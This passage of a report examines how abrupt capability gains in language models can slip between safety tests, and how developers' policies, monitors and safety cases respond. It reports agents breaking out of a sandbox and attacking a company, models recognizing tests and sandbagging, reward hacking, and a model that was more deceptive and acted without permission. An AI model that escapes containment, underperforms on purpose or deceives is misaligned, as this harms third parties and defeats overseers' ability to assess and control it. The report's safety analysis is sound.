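Another way to see progress below the visible threshold is to measure tiny success rates. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had each model attempt a problem until it succeeded once or twice, up to 100,000 times. If it needed K attempts for r successes, its success rate is about r/K. They then assumed that the rate P grows with the number of parameters N as

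P = exp(−c · N^(−α))

which follows if the loss on each token of the answer falls as a power of N. They trained models from 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, fitted a curve to each problem, and predicted the scores of a model with 2.4 billion.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
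| Programming, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Understanding dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The headline figure of 0.05% is the best of the four. The forecasts are accurate for such low rates, but they extend only 1.6 times beyond the largest model in the fit. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing hides any small improvement.

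On five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, success grew faster with model size than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain two circuits for a task, and that the better one determines its score. In an invented example, one circuit might have c = 5 and α = 0.2 and the other c = 30 and α = 1, with N in units of the smallest model.

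| Model size | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | About 0% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 14% | 74% |

A forecaster who had only models up to size 5 would fit the first circuit closely but predict 14% at size 100, where the true rate would be 74%. Hu and colleagues successfully fitted the two-circuit curve to their data, but they did not look for the circuits inside the models or use the curve to make predictions.

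### When no one knows the mechanism

Howe could watch for the previous-token head because Olsson and colleagues had already found that induction depends on it. For most abilities no such dependency is known, so someone would first have to train many small models in which the ability appears at different times, save their checkpoints often, and search them for signals that reliably appear before the ability does.

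When a researcher tests many candidate signals, some useless ones can pass by luck. If 100 useless signals would each give a false alarm in 30% of blocked runs, about three of them would give none in ten blocked runs. Any signal that passes therefore needs a second test on new runs, with all thresholds fixed in advance.

Blocked runs are also harder to make when the mechanism is unknown. Howe removed repetition from the training text because copying is learned from repetition, and designed the second language because it was clear what else a previous-token head could be used for. A researcher who doesn't know what an ability is built from can't be sure which data to remove, or which other tasks would produce the same signal. Removing too much would make the runs differ from normal ones in many ways, and an alarm could then pass the test by detecting those differences.

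The last step is to extend the forecast from small models to the large one. A developer usually trains a frontier model once, so there are no repeated runs from which to measure forecast error. Howe's results suggest that timing forecasts need to be recalibrated whenever the learning rate or batch size changes, and large runs normally differ from small ones in both.

Fine-tuning smaller models avoids much of this, because it requires a test and some examples of the task but no theory of how a model does it. However, the researchers expect brief training on examples to help less with abilities that combine many skills, such as working through a long task with tools, so the method can miss these. It is also unclear why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that would have come later, or it might bring out something the smaller model can already do. In the second case, the method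 would forecast when ordinary prompts can elicit an ability that the model already has.

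## Anticipating dangerous capabilities

Howe could forecast when a model would learn to copy because other researchers had already worked out how models copy. Nobody has published a comparable forecast of when a model will learn to break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. AI developers instead test checkpoints on tasks that resemble the dangerous one and use the results to decide whether to continue training or release the model. An ability that develops between two tests goes undetected at least until the second.

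Suppose that a developer sets an alarm level some way below the dangerous level, and that the ability takes w steps to climb from one to the other. If tests are Δ steps apart, and the climb is equally likely to start at any point between them, the chance that a test catches it on the way up is

w/Δ

when w is smaller than Δ, and 100% otherwise. With tests every 1,000 steps and a climb of 200 steps, the developer gets a warning in one run out of five. In the other four, the model is already dangerous at the next test, and has been for 400 steps on average. If checking a result and stopping the run takes r steps, the chance of a timely warning falls to (w − r)/Δ.

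A smooth increase in a dangerous capability is as much of a concern as a phase transition in the strict sense if it happens entirely between two tests.

### Where the worry came from

Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that total loss is predictable but particular abilities are not. They drew a policy lesson from this: predictable loss encourages companies to invest in larger models without knowing what those models will be able to do. Wei and colleagues reinforced the point the same year with their list of emergent abilities.

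Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2022 that larger models would differ in kind from smaller ones, and that safety research should not assume that future systems will resemble present ones. A year later he proposed two rules for guessing which abilities might appear: abilities that would lower the training loss are likely to arise eventually, and complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models and data grow. The rules suggest which abilities to look for, but not when they will appear.

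In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a more alarming prediction, which he called the sharp left turn. He expects an AI system's abilities to start generalizing to many new fields at about the same time, while the training that made it behave well fails to carry over. Safety methods that had passed every earlier test could then fail together. Soares compared this to human evolution, in which people became far more capable than their ancestors but stopped pursuing what evolution had selected for.

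Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that the comparison with evolution is misleading. Evolution shaped human learning only indirectly, and human abilities took off when people began to learn from one another. Developers already optimize what a network learns directly, so Pope saw no reason to expect a similar leap. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about scoring also weakens the other evidence for the worry, because it removes some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues relied on.

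The experiments in earlier sections support only part of Soares's argument. They show single abilities appearing abruptly, mostly in small networks. The closest thing to a broad change is the formation of induction heads, which improved predictions on many kinds of text at once, but these heads form very early in training.

### A simulated attack on a network

Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, have improved fairly steadily on broad indices that combine many benchmarks. Their progress on tasks that require a long chain of successes can look quite different.

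The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a 32-step simulated attack on a network. One model completed 16 steps on average. A later model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 tries, and a newer checkpoint of that model did so in 6 of 10.

Small improvements in reliability could produce such results. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt.

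| Chance of completing one step | Average number of steps completed | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95.3% | 16 | 21% |
| 96.3% | 18 | 30% |
| 98.4% | 25 | 60% |

Between the last two rows, the chance of completing a step rises by about 2 percentage points and the share of completed attacks doubles. The average number of steps completed rises more evenly, so it gives an earlier warning. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a single hard one can stop a model that handles all the others well.

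An attacker also needs only one success. At a 3% success rate, a hundred independent tries would include at least one success about 95% of the time. A score of 0 in 10 tries is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, because a model with a 3% success rate would get that score about 74% of the time.

The network-attack results compare different models and checkpoints, not many checkpoints from one run, so they can't show whether the ability jumped during training. Even the increase from 3 to 6 successes may be partly luck. If both checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that their scores differed by at least three.

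### When developers test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Companies typically test before deployment, during training and after deployment. Some early policies set testing intervals in effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for tests at every doubling. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

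The table treats each multiple as the spacing between tests within one run. The last column assumes that an ability rises from the alarm level to the dangerous level while total compute grows by 50%, and that this rise is equally likely to start at any point on a logarithmic scale of compute.

| Spacing of tests | Share of the run's compute between the last two tests | Chance that a test catches the climb |
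|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50% | 58% |
| Fourfold | 75% | 29% |
| Sixfold | 83% | 23% |

Spacing evaluations by multiples of compute works well for comparing models of different sizes. Within a single training run, however, it leaves the longest gap between evaluations at the end, when the model is most capable.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for early-warning tests with thresholds low enough to trigger an alert before a model could reach a critical capability level between rounds of testing. The threshold should therefore depend on how fast the capability can grow, which is hardest to know for capabilities that appear abruptly.

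Thresholds need a margin for another reason too. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, points out that people will get more out of a model after release than its developer did in testing.

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, so testing for a Critical capability just before release is too late.

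In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. Scheduled reports can lag behind when models are released in quick succession. OpenAI, for example, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra only about a month after GPT-6 Astra.

Public documents give less detail about what happens between tests. Since the system card for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic has described tests on several snapshots from different points in training, but it has mostly published a handful of scores rather than a curve showing how quickly an ability rose. The network-attack result likewise involves only two checkpoints of the later model.

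### Safety cases for continuing a run

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

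OpenAI went further on 28 September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI applies the idea to training itself.

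卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI plans to check such a document. A colleague from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert, the run pauses automatically. A new finding that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan for pausing all affected runs.

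Tests on today's checkpoint are direct evidence about today's model, but a safety case for continuing training must also cover models that don't exist yet. It therefore includes a forecast, even if the forecast is unstated, and abrupt learning makes that forecast especially difficult. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a distant goal, and cites the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as an obstacle to matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

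The guidelines partly get around the problem by limiting the damage an unexpected ability could do. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI suggests using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack its own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models train, and then fixing any weaknesses this exposes. This tests the sandboxes against abilities the model already has. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

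In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called the list a good set of aims but doubted that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the approach lists known risks one by one. That is a serious weakness if the next risk comes from an ability nobody has thought to list.

Developers also disagree about when the evidence requires a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

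By November, OpenAI had extended the idea of safety checkpoints to the whole path from training to release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. During training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and it relies more on alignment as the model gains wider access.

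### A smooth measure as a threshold

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed industry-wide capability thresholds, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a threshold. The thresholds would be based on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4 and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7.

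Perplexity usually changes smoothly, which makes it easier to predict when a run will reach a limit. But a smooth average can hide abrupt learning, as the work on single tokens and skills showed. Developers can therefore use a perplexity limit to decide when to stop and test, but not to determine which abilities have appeared. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from letting a model reason step by step.

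### Three causes of surprise

A model that unexpectedly passes a test for a dangerous capability may have acquired that capability suddenly. It may also have had the capability for some time without earlier tests bringing it out, as happened with the image models studied by Park, Okawa and colleagues. Or it may have recognized the earlier tests and behaved differently during them.

Retesting an older checkpoint that failed can help to tell these apart.

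| Cause | What a retest of the older checkpoint would show | Most useful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The ability formed suddenly | It still fails with the best prompts, tools and brief fine-tuning | Tests closer together, or a warning signal from inside the network |
| The tests did not bring it out | It passes with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning | More effort to elicit abilities at every test |
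| The model recognized the test | It passes when the test looks like ordinary use | More realistic tests and monitoring of real use |

Retesting a model after fine-tuning isn't conclusive, because fine-tuning can teach an ability as well as reveal one. A model that deliberately underperforms might also resist ordinary prompting. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the ability without the password. This is encouraging, but researchers had trained these models to hide the ability, and a model that did so deliberately without such training might behave differently.

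Surprises also arise when tests are too short or too unlike real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared only when staff used a model on long tasks. Running the old tests more often would not have helped. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access.

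OpenAI is concerned about models recognizing tests. Its framework lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a research category. Its September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognize that they are being tested and setting levels at which this blocks a run. They also recommend keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, because training against that reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

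A new version of a model can also do worse on a test than the previous one. According to thezvi, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission, and OpenAI cancelled its release. Ordinary testing revealed the problem before the public had access. But the example shows that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next, even when the two are close in time.

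### Watching the network from inside

Developmental interpretability, a research programme that Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues set out in 2023, offers another way to deal with abrupt learning. They proposed that if networks acquire much of their structure in distinct transitions, researchers could detect each transition as it happens and study the new structure on its own. This would be easier than analysing a finished network in which thousands of structures interact.

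The main safety advantage of such a method is that it does not depend on someone having written the right test. It may also work on a model that recognizes tests, since the model can change its answers more easily than the structure of its weights. Where internal structure forms before behaviour changes, as in modular addition, an internal signal could give a warning while test scores are still flat.

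The published results fall well short of this. Researchers used the local learning coefficient to divide the training of small transformers into stages, but they had to look separately for what changed in each. Howe's alarm covered one harmless ability with a known circuit. Measuring false alarms requires training runs in which the ability is blocked, and nobody knows how to block an ability such as planning a cyberattack, which draws on much of what a model learns.

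Frontier developers already monitor models' internal activity during training, but for a different purpose. OpenAI's August post describes detectors that check this activity at every token a model generates for signs of harmful behaviour, such as unauthorized access, and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a false positive within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computation as the activity it monitors. It might not detect a harmless-looking ability as it forms.

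Outside researchers may soon learn more. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four organizations, which will receive model checkpoints and training data when an assessment needs them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will mainly study how to monitor and debug training runs. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable.

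### The case for frequent tests with margins

Developers can already test models frequently, without a theory of how the models work. A test of a model's ability to attack networks measures something close to the actual danger, whereas developers need evidence to link an internal signal to that danger. They can run automated tests on many checkpoints and leave slow ones, such as trials with human volunteers, until an automated score reaches the alarm level.

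Better measurement can also reveal progress while the ordinary pass rate is still zero. Evaluators can count completed steps, attempt a task many times to measure small success rates, or briefly fine-tune each checkpoint on the task. The fine-tuning forecasts held over about a two- to fourfold increase in compute, depending on the benchmark, so testing at every doubling would usually include at least one test within the warning period.

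Testing for early signs of a dangerous capability works only if someone has thought of the danger and the model performs as well as it can on the test. It also fails if the ability has no partial form that a test can measure. The ability that models gained through reinforcement learning on DELTA problems had almost no such form and appeared quickly, and reward hacking can take over just as quickly. Tests run a few weeks apart would miss both changes.

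For known dangers, the evidence now favours frequent tests with generous safety margins as the main safeguard, backed by sandboxes in case a test misses something. Developers could run the full set of tests at fixed intervals and also whenever the local learning coefficient or the distribution of a model's outputs changed unusually fast, which would make the timing less arbitrary. False alarms would matter much less here than in a forecast, because each would lead to one extra round of testing rather than a halted run. Missed transitions are a harder problem, since a single dangerous skill might change a frontier model's overall statistics too little to trigger an extra test.
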